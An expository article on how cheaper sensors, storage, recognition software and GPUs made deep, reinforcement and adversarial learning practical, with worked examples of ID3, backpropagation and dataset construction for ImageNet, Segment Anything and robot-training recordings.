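# How Progress in Hardware and Software Enabled Deep, Reinforcement and Adversarial Learning at Scale

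## Inductive learning and how the newer methods differ from it

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. For decades its most common practical form was inductive learning. People gathered a modest number of examples, described each one by a few chosen features, labelled it with the right answer, and ran a program that inferred a general rule. Other kinds of learning have since become central to the field. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, which learn features from raw data such as pixels, sound or text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high scores. In adversarial learning, a program improves against an opponent that is also learning or optimising.

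None of these methods is new. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes programs that adjusted their own internal parameters to play games or balance poles as a large part of the early work on learning. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) dates the main training method for deep networks to the 1960s and 1970s. The methods now work better and are more widely used, and the usual explanation is better material resources. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) credits large datasets, large models and fairly cheap parallel computing. Testing that explanation requires knowing what the older practice consisted of and which parts of it changed.

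### Inferring a rule from labelled examples

Inductive learning became popular partly because it saved labour. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reached a diagnosis or recommendation by applying explicit rules, and a complex task could need hundreds or thousands of them. A "knowledge engineer" extracted the rules by interviewing a specialist, at a rate that Quinlan put at a few per day. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems, called this the bottleneck problem, a name that others adopted. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) proposed that specialists supply examples of their decisions and a program find the rules, because specialists are better at supplying good examples than at stating the rules behind them.

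Quinlan's program, ID3, does this by building a decision tree, which is a set of tests in which each result determines the next test, until a branch ends in an answer. The teaching example, which textbooks still use, describes 14 Saturday mornings by four attributes: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (true or false). Each morning is also labeled yes or no according to whether it suits an unspecified activity. Nine are yes and five are no.

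ID3 first has to pick an attribute for the top of the tree. It picks the one that removes the most uncertainty about the label, and it measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A group with equal numbers of yes and no has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. A group with only one kind of label has an entropy of 0. For nine yes and five no the figure is

−(9/14) log₂(9/14) − (5/14) log₂(5/14) = 0.940 bits.

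Sorting the mornings by outlook produces three smaller groups:

| Outlook | Mornings | Yes | No | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

The average entropy after the split, weighted by each group's share of the mornings, is (5/14 × 0.971) + (4/14 × 0) + (5/14 × 0.971) = 0.694 bits. The information gain of outlook is the difference, 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits (0.247 without the intermediate rounding). The same calculation gives 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so outlook goes at the top of the tree. ID3 then repeats the procedure inside each group. Every overcast morning is a yes, so that branch ends. Humidity separates the sunny mornings perfectly and wind separates the rainy ones, so the finished tree does not use temperature.

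The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different descriptions of a morning. The table holds 14 of them, and the tree also gives an answer for the other 22. For Quinlan, the essence of induction is "to move beyond the training set", the examples from which the program learns. The 14 rows don't guarantee that the other 22 answers are right. Many trees fit all 14 mornings, and the reason for preferring a simple one is a general belief that simple rules are more likely to reflect something real. In practice, simple trees often classified new cases well. ID3 built trees from a random fifth of the 715 distinct cases in a chess endgame problem, and they classified more than 84% of the rest correctly.

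Other programs of the period searched for the rule in different ways. The method in Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) kept track of every rule still consistent with the examples. Williams College's *Inductive Learning as Search* illustrates the idea with days that are good for water sports. After a few good days, "sunny", "warm", "sunny and warm" and "sunny and warm with strong wind" might all fit. A bad day that was sunny but cold would rule out "sunny" but not the other three. Ryszard Michalski's AQ programs, which include AQ15, looked for logical statements that covered all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Usually several statements qualify, and the program chooses among them by a criterion that the user sets.

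### What people had to supply

All of these programs start from a table of cases that somebody has already filled in. The cases might come from an existing archive, such as patient records, or from an expert who composed a teaching set, leaving out near-duplicates and deliberately adding rare cases. Choosing the columns took more thought. Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe this work in unusual detail in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, for a system that covered 17 diseases. They chose 41 descriptors for their relevance to diagnosis and for how easily a grower could report them from the field. They then listed the permitted values of each, avoiding any distinction too fine to affect a diagnosis. Plant pathologists supplied the labels by diagnosing a few hundred cases.

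From the labelled cases, the program derived rules that a pathologist could read and dispute. One of its two conditions for purple seed stain is that the leaves are normal and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size. The induced rules put the correct disease first in 97.6% of 340 cases, compared with 71.8% for rules that the pathologists had dictated. Much of this gap reflects poor ranking, because the dictated rules listed the correct disease somewhere among their suggestions in 96.9% of cases. The result still supports the argument for induction, because pathologists' labels led to better rules than their own explanations did.

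The choice of features limits what any learner can find. In Quinlan's chess problem, 49 yes-or-no features reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 distinct cases. Any two positions with the same description had to receive the same answer, so the people who designed the features had done much of the generalising before ID3 started. This helps when the features are good, but incomplete features limit accuracy. Michalski and colleagues tested AQ15 on records of 148 to 339 patients in three areas of medicine, with 9 to 18 features each. Its best result for the location of a primary tumour was 41%, about the same as the 42% scored by four cancer specialists. The recorded features could not fully separate patients whose tumours were in different places, and more computing would not have fixed that. AQ15 could construct some new features, but only by applying background rules that people had given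 it.

Labels mattered at least as much. Quinlan replaced values in a related chess dataset with random ones. Fully randomizing the single most sensitive feature raised the error rate to 10.8%, while randomizing all the labels raised it to 49.6%, no better than chance.

Computing time was not much of an obstacle for this kind of learning. ID3 found correct trees for training sets of up to 30,000 objects with up to 50 attributes, and its running time grew only in proportion to the number of examples, the number of attributes and the size of the tree. The scarce input was human description of the examples, and this was true well beyond decision trees. According to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), for decades building a pattern-recognition system took careful engineering and considerable expertise in the subject to turn raw data into features that a learning program could use.

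### Neural networks, training and graphics processors

A neural network computes its answer with arithmetic, whereas a decision tree reaches one through a series of tests. The network consists of many simple connected units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the outcome. In a deep network the units form many layers, of which the first receives the raw data and the last produces the answer. The weights are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and learning means finding good values for them.

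The standard way to find the weights is gradient descent. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, that multiplies its input. If w starts at 1 and the right output for an input of 2 is 6, the network outputs 2 instead. Half the squared difference, a common measure of error, is ½ × (2 − 6)² = 8. The slope of the error with respect to w is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8, so raising w will lower the error. Raising it by a tenth of the slope's size, to 1.8, changes the output to 3.6 and reduces the error to 2.88. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 1.04, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero.

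A real network adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way, usually estimating the slopes from a small batch of examples at a time. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for this line of work, say they find it very surprising that such a simple procedure works so well, given large training sets and huge amounts of computation.

This repeated adjustment is called training. When the network is used afterward, its weights normally stay fixed and it only computes outputs from new inputs. ID3 also separates training, which builds the tree, from use, in which the tree classifies a new morning. For a large network, training takes far more arithmetic than a single use.

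Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplications and additions that do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs many of them at once finishes far sooner than one that performs them one at a time. Graphics processors (GPUs) are such chips. Engineers designed them to process images, where the same operation applies to many pixels, and researchers later found that they also suited neural networks.

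### What "shift" refers to

In the wide sense, all of these methods are still inductive. A network trained on labelled photographs infers a rule from them and applies it to new photographs. Chawla and colleagues define supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, as finding a function that maps inputs to answers and generalises to unseen pairs. That definition fits ID3 as well as it fits a deep network. RL also moves from cases to a rule, because it applies lessons from past attempts to new situations.

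Inductive learning here means the narrower practice in which people select the cases, describe them by chosen features and label them. That practice declined through several separate changes, which happened at different times.

One difference is that deep networks learn their own features. When a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, the main change in the human work was that people no longer designed the features by hand. They still collected and labelled the images, more than a million for the training set. Early deep learning therefore increased the demand for human labels.

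Another change is in the training signal, the information a learner uses to adjust itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label contains little of this information. A label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average, which is about 10 bits for a thousand categories. By the same measure, each yes or no in the weather table conveys 0.940 bits, and all 14 together convey about 13. A reward in RL also conveys little information. Images, sound and video contain far more, and a learner can use it without labels if it is trained to fill in a missing part of the data. Pre-training, the first stage of training a large model, usually works this way.

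An RL program learns from the consequences of its actions, and those actions also affect which training cases it sees, so the cases are not drawn up in advance. A program that turns left, for example, then sees what lies to the left. Schmidhuber states the difference formally, noting that supervised learning assumes the learner's outputs do not affect its later inputs, whereas in RL they do.

Training examples can also come from another neural network. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other, and as the fakes improve, the second network gets harder examples that no person had to select.

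The last change is scale. The correct tree for Quinlan's 715 chess cases had about 150 nodes. The network that won in 2012 had 60 million parameters, and in 2022 Chawla and colleagues wrote that models with around a hundred billion were not uncommon. Nodes and parameters are different units, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

| Kind of learning | Source of the cases | Source of the features | Source of the training signal |
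|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees and rule induction | People collect or compose them | People choose them | People's labels |
| Deep learning on labelled data | People collect them, in much larger numbers | The network learns them | People's labels |
| Pre-training on raw data | Existing text, images or sound, which people gather and filter | The network learns them | The missing or next piece of the data |
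| Reinforcement learning | The learner's own actions, in a setting that people build or choose | Usually learned, if the learner is a deep network | A score from a program, a model or a person |
| Adversarial learning | An opponent, often together with real data | Usually learned | Success or failure against the opponent |

A single system can combine methods from several rows, for example by going through pre-training, then learning from labelled examples, then from scores. People are involved in every row, since somebody chooses the data, builds the setting or writes the scoring rule. They can supply fewer labels without reducing human oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system is learning, judge it, and correct or stop it.

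### Is predicting the next word inductive learning?

Language models do not fit these definitions neatly. Chawla and colleagues use the sentence "julia is a better language than python", about two programming languages. A network can be trained on this sentence by hiding the word "language", having the network predict it, and using the error to adjust the weights. Many language models are trained in a similar way, except that the hidden word is always the next one.

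Predicting a hidden word from the words around it is induction in the wide sense, because the network learns from existing sentences and must handle new ones. It also has the form of supervised learning, with the surrounding words as the input and the hidden word as the answer. ID3 could learn to predict the next word from a table whose columns are "previous word", "word before that" and so on, but a person would have to decide which columns matter. A language model receives the running text and learns which earlier words help predict the next one, so it doesn't meet the narrow definition of induction, which requires a person to choose the features.

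It is less clear whether next-word prediction learns from labels. Its practical attraction is that nobody has to annotate the text, which is slow and expensive work. Yet a person wrote the word "language" in that sentence, and in this respect the correct answer is as much a human product as a pathologist's diagnosis of a soybean plant. The pathologist, however, was labelling a case for a learning program, while the writer was telling readers about programming languages. It therefore seems best to count next-word prediction as inductive only in the wide sense, though its signal still comes from people. They produced it for other purposes, and it became available for training because someone had recorded and stored it.

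## Sensing, recognition and storage: where the training data came from

Training on pictures, speech or movement depends on stored recordings, just as next-word prediction depends on stored text. Recordings became plentiful because the sensors that turn light, sound and motion into digital files became cheap, as did the storage that let people and companies keep those files. Recognition software, which reads, transcribes or outlines what a recording contains, then turned some of the files into training examples.

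Sensing, recognition and storage mattered to different degrees for different data. People typed most web text straight into computers, so it depended heavily on storage and hardly at all on cameras. Photograph collections needed both cameras and storage, and the newest datasets for training robots needed all three advances.

### From the $25,000 camera to the phone

An image sensor is a chip that converts light into electrical signals, which a computer can store as numbers. Willard Boyle and George Smith created an early and successful type, the charge-coupled device (CCD), at Bell Labs in 1969, but digital cameras remained specialist equipment for decades. Kodak's DCS 100, launched in 1991, cost up to $25,000 and took 1.3-megapixel pictures (1.3 million dots each), according to IEEE Spectrum's *KAF-1300 Image Sensor*. That is about $19,000 per megapixel. The photographer also had to carry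 a 5-kilogram storage unit on a shoulder strap, and it held only about 150 uncompressed pictures.

The CCD was part of the problem because it shifts electric charge across the chip before measuring it, which takes power and time, and because manufacturers found it hard to put the rest of the camera's electronics on the same chip. PetaPixel's *The 60-Year History of Digital Image Sensors As Told By Those Involved*, which summarises a review by three sensor engineers, describes two efforts to replace the CCD in the 1990s. One aimed to make cheap single-chip cameras. The other, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, aimed to make very small, high-performance cameras, because some space cameras were as big as a small refrigerator. Both used CMOS, the technology used in ordinary computer chips, and all consumer digital cameras now have CMOS sensors.

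Phone makers shipped about 1.2 billion smartphones in 2024, nearly all with cameras, and industry estimates suggest that people take well over a trillion photographs a year. Many of these are stored on company servers. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) lists smartphones, satellite positioning and online services among the reasons internet companies could collect huge amounts of audio, video, text and user logs.

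### Keeping data before knowing its use

Around 1990, hard-disk space cost several dollars a megabyte, or several million dollars a terabyte. By 2000 a terabyte cost roughly $10,000. In 2007 Hitachi announced the first one-terabyte drive for desktop computers at $399. By 2010 such a drive cost less than $100, and in the early 2020s large drives cost less than $20 a terabyte. Most of the fall in price came before deep learning became popular.

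In 2017, Stoica and colleagues expected growth in storage capacity to slow sharply, with disks and memory chips doubling in capacity only once in the following decade. This was somewhat pessimistic for disks, as the largest drives grew from about 14 terabytes in 2017 to 36 in 2025, but memory prices did rise in 2025 and 2026.

Cheap storage lets a project keep its raw material and decide later what to learn from it. The soybean project in the previous section had to choose its 41 descriptors before collecting data, because growers would record only the items on the form.

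Some training data came from web crawlers, programs that download a page, follow its links to other pages and download those as well. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has used them since 2008 to collect billions of web pages, which it publishes for anyone to use. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, partly on text from Common Crawl's 2016 to 2019 crawls. Some of that text was collected before Google researchers published the network design behind GPT-3 in 2017. The text needed filtering before it could be used. OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, partly by training a program to recognise pages that resembled better writing.

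Pictures from the web posed a harder problem, because a photograph doesn't come with a reliable description. In 2008, researchers at MIT and New York University released 80 Million Tiny Images, which they had gathered over eight months by searching the web for about 75,000 nouns. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, and the collection took up 760 gigabytes. They labeled each picture with the noun they had searched for. These labels were so unreliable that people relabeled the pictures used in CIFAR-10, a popular dataset drawn from the collection.

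### How ImageNet was built

ImageNet supplied the images for the contest that a deep network won in 2012. It combined web search with human checking on a very large scale. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning it in 2006. Its categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific, so "German shepherd" sits several levels below "mammal".

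*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how the ImageNet team collected and labeled pictures. The team searched for each category's synonyms on several search engines and in several languages, sometimes adding words from the next broader category. The category searched for became the proposed label for each picture returned. The team then showed grids of these pictures to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for pay. The workers read a description of the category, with links to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that matched. Several workers saw each grid. The team added a picture to ImageNet only if a large enough majority chose it, and set the required majority separately for each category.

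The workers were therefore confirming a label that a search engine had suggested, which is much faster than naming what is in a picture. They averaged about 50 images a minute. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 people in 167 countries sorted more than 160 million candidates, of which about 14 million, in nearly 22,000 categories, were kept. Deng and colleagues (2009) first described the project in *ImageNet*, when it had 3.2 million pictures. They were aiming for about 50 million, which they never reached, and argued that traditional ways of collecting data could no longer produce a dataset that large.

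ImageNet depended on cheap cameras, because people had to take the photographs, and on cheap storage, because the full set takes up about 1.3 terabytes. It made little use of recognition software. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes annotation as harder than the two earlier steps, choosing the categories and collecting candidate images. Human checking left errors, and later researchers estimated that more than 6% of the labels in the ImageNet contest's validation set, which entrants used to measure accuracy, were wrong.

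### Software that makes its own labels

Confirming that a picture shows a dog takes about a second, but drawing around the dog takes much longer. Such an outline, called a segmentation mask, marks every pixel that belongs to the object, and a program needs many examples to learn to draw one. The web has plenty of photographs but almost no masks. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, describes a three-stage "data engine" in which a model helps people label pictures and then learns from those labels.

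In the first stage, professional annotators clicked on an object, the model proposed an outline, and the annotators corrected it with a digital brush and eraser. The team initially trained the model on public datasets, then retrained it six times on the new masks. As its proposals improved, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14.

Annotators had outlined objects in order of prominence, so the collection lacked small and obscure ones. In the second stage, the model filled in all its high-confidence masks before annotators saw the picture, and they outlined the remaining objects. The average annotation time went back up to 34 seconds because these objects were harder to outline.

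The third stage used no annotators. The program placed a 32-by-32 grid of points on each picture, and the model generated masks for the objects at each point. A point on a shirt button might belong to the button, the shirt or the person, so the model could return several masks for one point. The program kept a mask if the model's confidence estimate was high and the outline barely moved when the cut-off for including a pixel changed slightly. It then removed duplicates.

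| Stage | People's part in making the masks | Pictures | New masks | Human time per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Clicked on objects and corrected outlines | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Semi-automatic | Outlined objects that the model had left | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Automatic | None | 11 million | 1.1 billion | None |

The model made 99.1% of the masks without human help. At 14 seconds each, 1.1 billion masks would have taken more than 4 million hours, or about 2,100 people working full time for a year.

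To check the quality, Mintun and colleagues had annotators improve all the automatic masks in 500 random pictures, about 50,000 masks in total. They then measured the overlap between the original and improved masks, dividing the area covered by both by the area covered by either. The overlap was above 90% for 94% of the masks, whereas earlier studies had put the agreement between two human annotators at 85 to 91%. This comparison probably overstates the quality of the masks somewhat, because annotators who adjust an existing outline will tend to end up closer to it than annotators who draw their own. The better evidence is that a model trained only on the automatic masks did nearly as well as one trained on all of the masks.

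The annotators never recorded what objects these masks showed. Meta's successor system, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), finds everything in a picture that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its training data needed a phrase for each picture and a mask for every matching object, along with many phrases for things that were not there. In its data engine, one model suggests phrases and another draws the masks. The masks are then checked for quality and for missing objects, and if any object is missing, a person corrects the masks by hand.

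People did all the checking at first. Carion and colleagues then used those decisions to train two versions of Llama, Meta's language model, to do the checks instead. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of several human annotators. The AI verifiers scored 77.7% on mask quality and 81.1% on missing objects, compared with 75% and 81.8% for an individual person. The average human time per picture and phrase fell from 90 seconds without any of these aids to 23 seconds with the full system. Most of the saving came from phrases for absent objects, where the time fell from 71 seconds to 6. When the object was present, it fell only from 236 seconds to 152, because people still had to make the corrections.

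The system produced 52 million masks in a high-quality set that people helped check and correct, and 1.4 billion in a set that no one checked or corrected. The second set makes up about 96% of the total, slightly below the 2023 figure, but the task was harder.

The masks that people had helped make were still more useful for training. A smaller version of the model scored 23.7 on Meta's benchmark after training on older datasets. Adding the high-quality set raised the score to 45.5, while adding nearly half of the fully automatic set instead raised it to 32.8. The gap was smaller in a test on pictures of food, where the automatic labels covered the same subject as the benchmark. There, a model trained on machine-checked labels eventually caught up with one trained on human-checked labels, provided that both also trained on older human-checked data from other subjects.

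"Without people" is only partly accurate. Nobody looked at the individual masks, but the verifiers were trained on roughly ten million high-quality human annotations. The engine therefore applies human judgements at a larger scale, and can repeat the mistakes in them at that scale too.

### Turning speech into text

Speech recognition does for recorded speech what segmentation does for photographs. It also produces transcripts that a language model can learn from, so podcasts, lectures and videos become sources of training text even if no person has transcribed them.

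OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts. Its developers tried to remove machine-generated transcripts because earlier research on translation had found that mixing machine output into the training data could make a system worse. The *New York Times* reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had then used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4, a later language model, on the text. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of continuous speech comes to about 9 billion words. Transcribing it by hand would take 4 million hours if each hour of speech took four hours to type.

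Producing this text required speech recognition as well as cheap microphones and storage. The videos had been online for years, but language models could not use what people said in them until a program could transcribe it cheaply and fairly accurately.

### Recording people to train robots

A robot that learns to fold a shirt needs examples of movement. The usual source has been teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and actions. This is slow and ties up an expensive machine. Several groups now record people instead, with cameras on their heads or devices on their hands.

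In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a model on 20,854 hours of video, nearly all of it from cameras worn in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Plain video contains no measurements of hand movement, so the researchers used existing recognition software to estimate the camera's motion and the positions of 21 points on each hand. They converted these into the joint angles of a robot hand, and the model learned to predict the movements. The estimates were noisy, so the researchers included 829 hours of more precise recordings from a headset that tracks the wearer's fingers.

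They trained versions of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours. The prediction error fell by about the same amount each time the hours doubled. After further training on robot demonstrations, the average score on a set of tasks that included sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000, where 1 means completing the whole task, and it was still rising at the largest size. The fit to the five points is very close, but the published formula for the error, 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(hours), cannot be right as printed, because it gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The reported trend may still hold, but the error cannot keep falling by the same amount with every doubling forever.

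One of their experiments separates the effect of recognition from that of sensing. When the model learned wrist movements but not finger movements from the human recordings, it did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. The cameras recorded the fingers in both cases, so the difference came from what the software extracted.

The robotics company Generalist has collected far more. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of people's manual work, with more than 10,000 hours arriving each week. The company found that error on a new task followed a power law:

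L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the amount of pre-training data, and D꜀ and α are constants that the company fitted to its results. Under this rule, each doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, 2^α. If α were 0.1, a doubling would cut the error by about 7%. Unlike the EgoScale formula, a power law never reaches zero, but each doubling reduces the error by a smaller absolute amount than the last.

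Versions of GEN-0 with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the training data grew, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company found that the quality and variety of the recordings mattered more than their quantity.

Its next model, GEN-1, followed in April 2026 and used more than 500,000 hours of recordings. Generalist reports that the pre-training data came from cheap wearable devices and included no robot recordings. With about an hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a version without pre-training averaged 19%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that the recordings helped, because pre-training on them was the main difference. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, since Generalist also changed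 its training methods and used more computing power. Success rates on other tasks the company tried did not reach 99%.

### Is physical data still scarce?

In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Apple, who made 829 hours of finger-tracking recordings, point out that skilled handwork has no equivalent of the internet's stores of text and images. Web text already existed, but hardly anyone films their hands all day, so collecting this data means asking people to wear recording equipment. Workers who record for Generalist wear "data hands", pincers that capture small movements and video (*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*).

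Both GEN-0 and EgoScale were still improving with more recordings at the largest sizes tested, so data was still one of the things limiting them. That makes it hard to accept literally the claim in Generalist's announcement of GEN-0 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". EgoScale also still needed some data from robots. Besides the 20,854 hours, it used about 50 hours of people doing tabletop tasks in view of cameras placed like the robot's, 4 hours of the robot doing similar tasks, and usually 100 robot demonstrations for each final task.

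The shortage has still eased quickly. *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) lists collections of first-person video that grew from 829 hours (EgoDex) to 1,362 (another shared project) and then to 20,000 (EgoScale). Generalist's 500,000 hours amount to 57 years of continuous recording. A company can add 10,000 hours a week with about 250 people each recording for 40 hours, far fewer than the 49,000 who sorted pictures for ImageNet.

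Robots also need fewer examples of each new task after this kind of pre-training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, tested a model on ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the model succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten training steps on five minutes of demonstrations, it reached 83%. A person recorded some of the demonstrations using a pair of handheld grippers instead of a robot.

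## Deep learning and the processors and software that made it practical

A deep network can learn from millions of pictures or billions of words only if a computer can do the arithmetic in a reasonable time. Most of that arithmetic comes from backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in the network should change. Backpropagation consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so chips designed for video games suited it well.

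### Backpropagation step by step

Gradient descent requires the slope of the error with respect to every weight. In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through all the layers after it. Changing the weight slightly and running the network again would give an estimate of its slope, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for each small step of learning. Backpropagation computes every slope with one forward and one backward pass through the network, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes.

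*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation widely known, although others had worked out versions of it earlier. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each. Suppose the input is 2, the first weight is 3, the second weight is 0.5 and the correct output is 6.

1. The forward pass computes the first layer's output, 3 × 2 = 6, and then the network's output, 0.5 × 6 = 3. The error is ½ × (3 − 6)² = 4.5.
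2. The backward pass starts at the end. The slope of the error with respect to the network's output is 3 − 6 = −3.
3. The slope for the second weight is −3 times the number that the weight multiplied, so −3 × 6 = −18.
4. The slope with respect to the first layer's output is −3 times the second weight, so −3 × 0.5 = −1.5.
5. The slope for the first weight is −1.5 times its input, so −1.5 × 2 = −3.

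Moving each weight by a hundredth of its slope, in the direction that lowers the error, gives new weights of 3.03 and 0.68. The output rises to 4.12 and the error falls to 1.77.

Step 4 makes the method work for deep networks. Once the computer has the slope for a layer's output, it can treat that layer as the last one and repeat the procedure back to the input. Real units also apply a simple non-linear function to their sums, so the backward pass multiplies by the slope of that function too. Steps 3 and 5 reuse numbers from the forward pass, so the computer normally has to store every layer's outputs until the backward pass reaches them. Training therefore needs much more memory than using the finished network.

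Rumelhart and colleagues tested the method on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network was trained to output the relative when given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt". It went through 100 of the 104 facts 1,500 times, and its output was then correct for the other four. The inputs gave each person a separate unit and contained nothing about nationality or generation, but one unit in the middle of the network came to separate the English from the Italians, another recorded generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. With ID3, someone would have had to supply these attributes as columns in the data.

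### Why the work reduces to matrix multiplication

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, which form a table, or matrix, of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own column of weights and adds up the results. Matrix multiplication is exactly this operation, carried out for all the columns. If 100 examples go through the layer together, their inputs form a second matrix, X, and a single multiplication by the weights, W, gives every unit's sum for every example:

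Y = XW

The backward pass needs two more multiplications of the same size. If G holds the slopes of the error with respect to Y, then

slopes for the weights = XᵀG

slopes for the layer's inputs = GWᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The first formula does the work of steps 3 and 5 in the small example, and the second does the work of step 4.

In each of the three multiplications, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example. Each of these counts as one FLOP, or floating-point operation, so training costs about 6 FLOP per weight per example. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives the rule for language models, where the "example" is a token, meaning a word or a piece of a word:

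training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out the computation language models use to compare tokens with one another. In a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, this computation exceeds the rest only when the model processes more than about 64,000 tokens at once. The rule also fails for networks that apply the same weight at many places in an image, because each use requires extra arithmetic.

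### Graphics chips and the 2009 speed-ups

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has to run any program quickly, including programs in which each step depends on the last, so much of its chip area is used for caches and control circuits. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic circuits, which suits matrix multiplication.

At first, GPUs were hard to use for anything except graphics. Game designers wanted custom lighting effects, so manufacturers let them run small programs on the chip, and researchers began to use these for other calculations. *The artificial intelligence renaissance* (Tan and Lim, 2018) reports that the early users had to express their algorithms as graphics commands. NVIDIA's CUDA, released in 2007, let programmers write parallel programs in a version of C instead.

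Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much faster large networks could be trained on a graphics card. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280, which has 240 small cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, with the dual-core CPU in the same computer. They trained the networks one layer at a time on unlabelled patches of photographs, using a method that, like backpropagation, relies on matrix multiplication. The table gives the training time for a million examples.

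| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

The 72.6-fold speed-up somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage. Between the second and third rows, the number of weights grew about ninefold and the GPU's time 7.5-fold, but the CPU's time grew 31-fold. The speed-up therefore jumped mostly because the CPU handled large matrices badly. Networks in which each unit took input from just a small patch of the picture ran only about 10 times faster on the GPU, because they involved many small matrices.

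Even a tenfold speedup let researchers try much larger networks. Raina and colleagues cut the time to train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The published networks they listed for comparison had between 1.6 million and 3.8 million weights.

### Moving the numbers to the chip

Raina and colleagues also found that arithmetic often took up only a small part of the running time. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and the GPU was calculating for only 0.5% of that time. The rest was spent copying numbers between the computer's main memory and the graphics card. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and copied examples to it infrequently, in large groups.

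A similar problem exists inside the card, between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists arithmetic speed, bandwidth (the speed at which data can move) and the amount of memory as the limits on any computation. Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than bandwidth. The GTX 580, a graphics card from 2010, could do 1.58 trillion FLOP a second and read 192 gigabytes a second from its memory, according to the specification sheet *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011). NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do 989 trillion a second with 16-bit numbers and read 3,350 gigabytes a second. Arithmetic speed rose about 626-fold and bandwidth about 17-fold. To stay fully occupied, the GTX 580 had to do about 8 FLOP for each byte it read, while the H100 has to do about 295.

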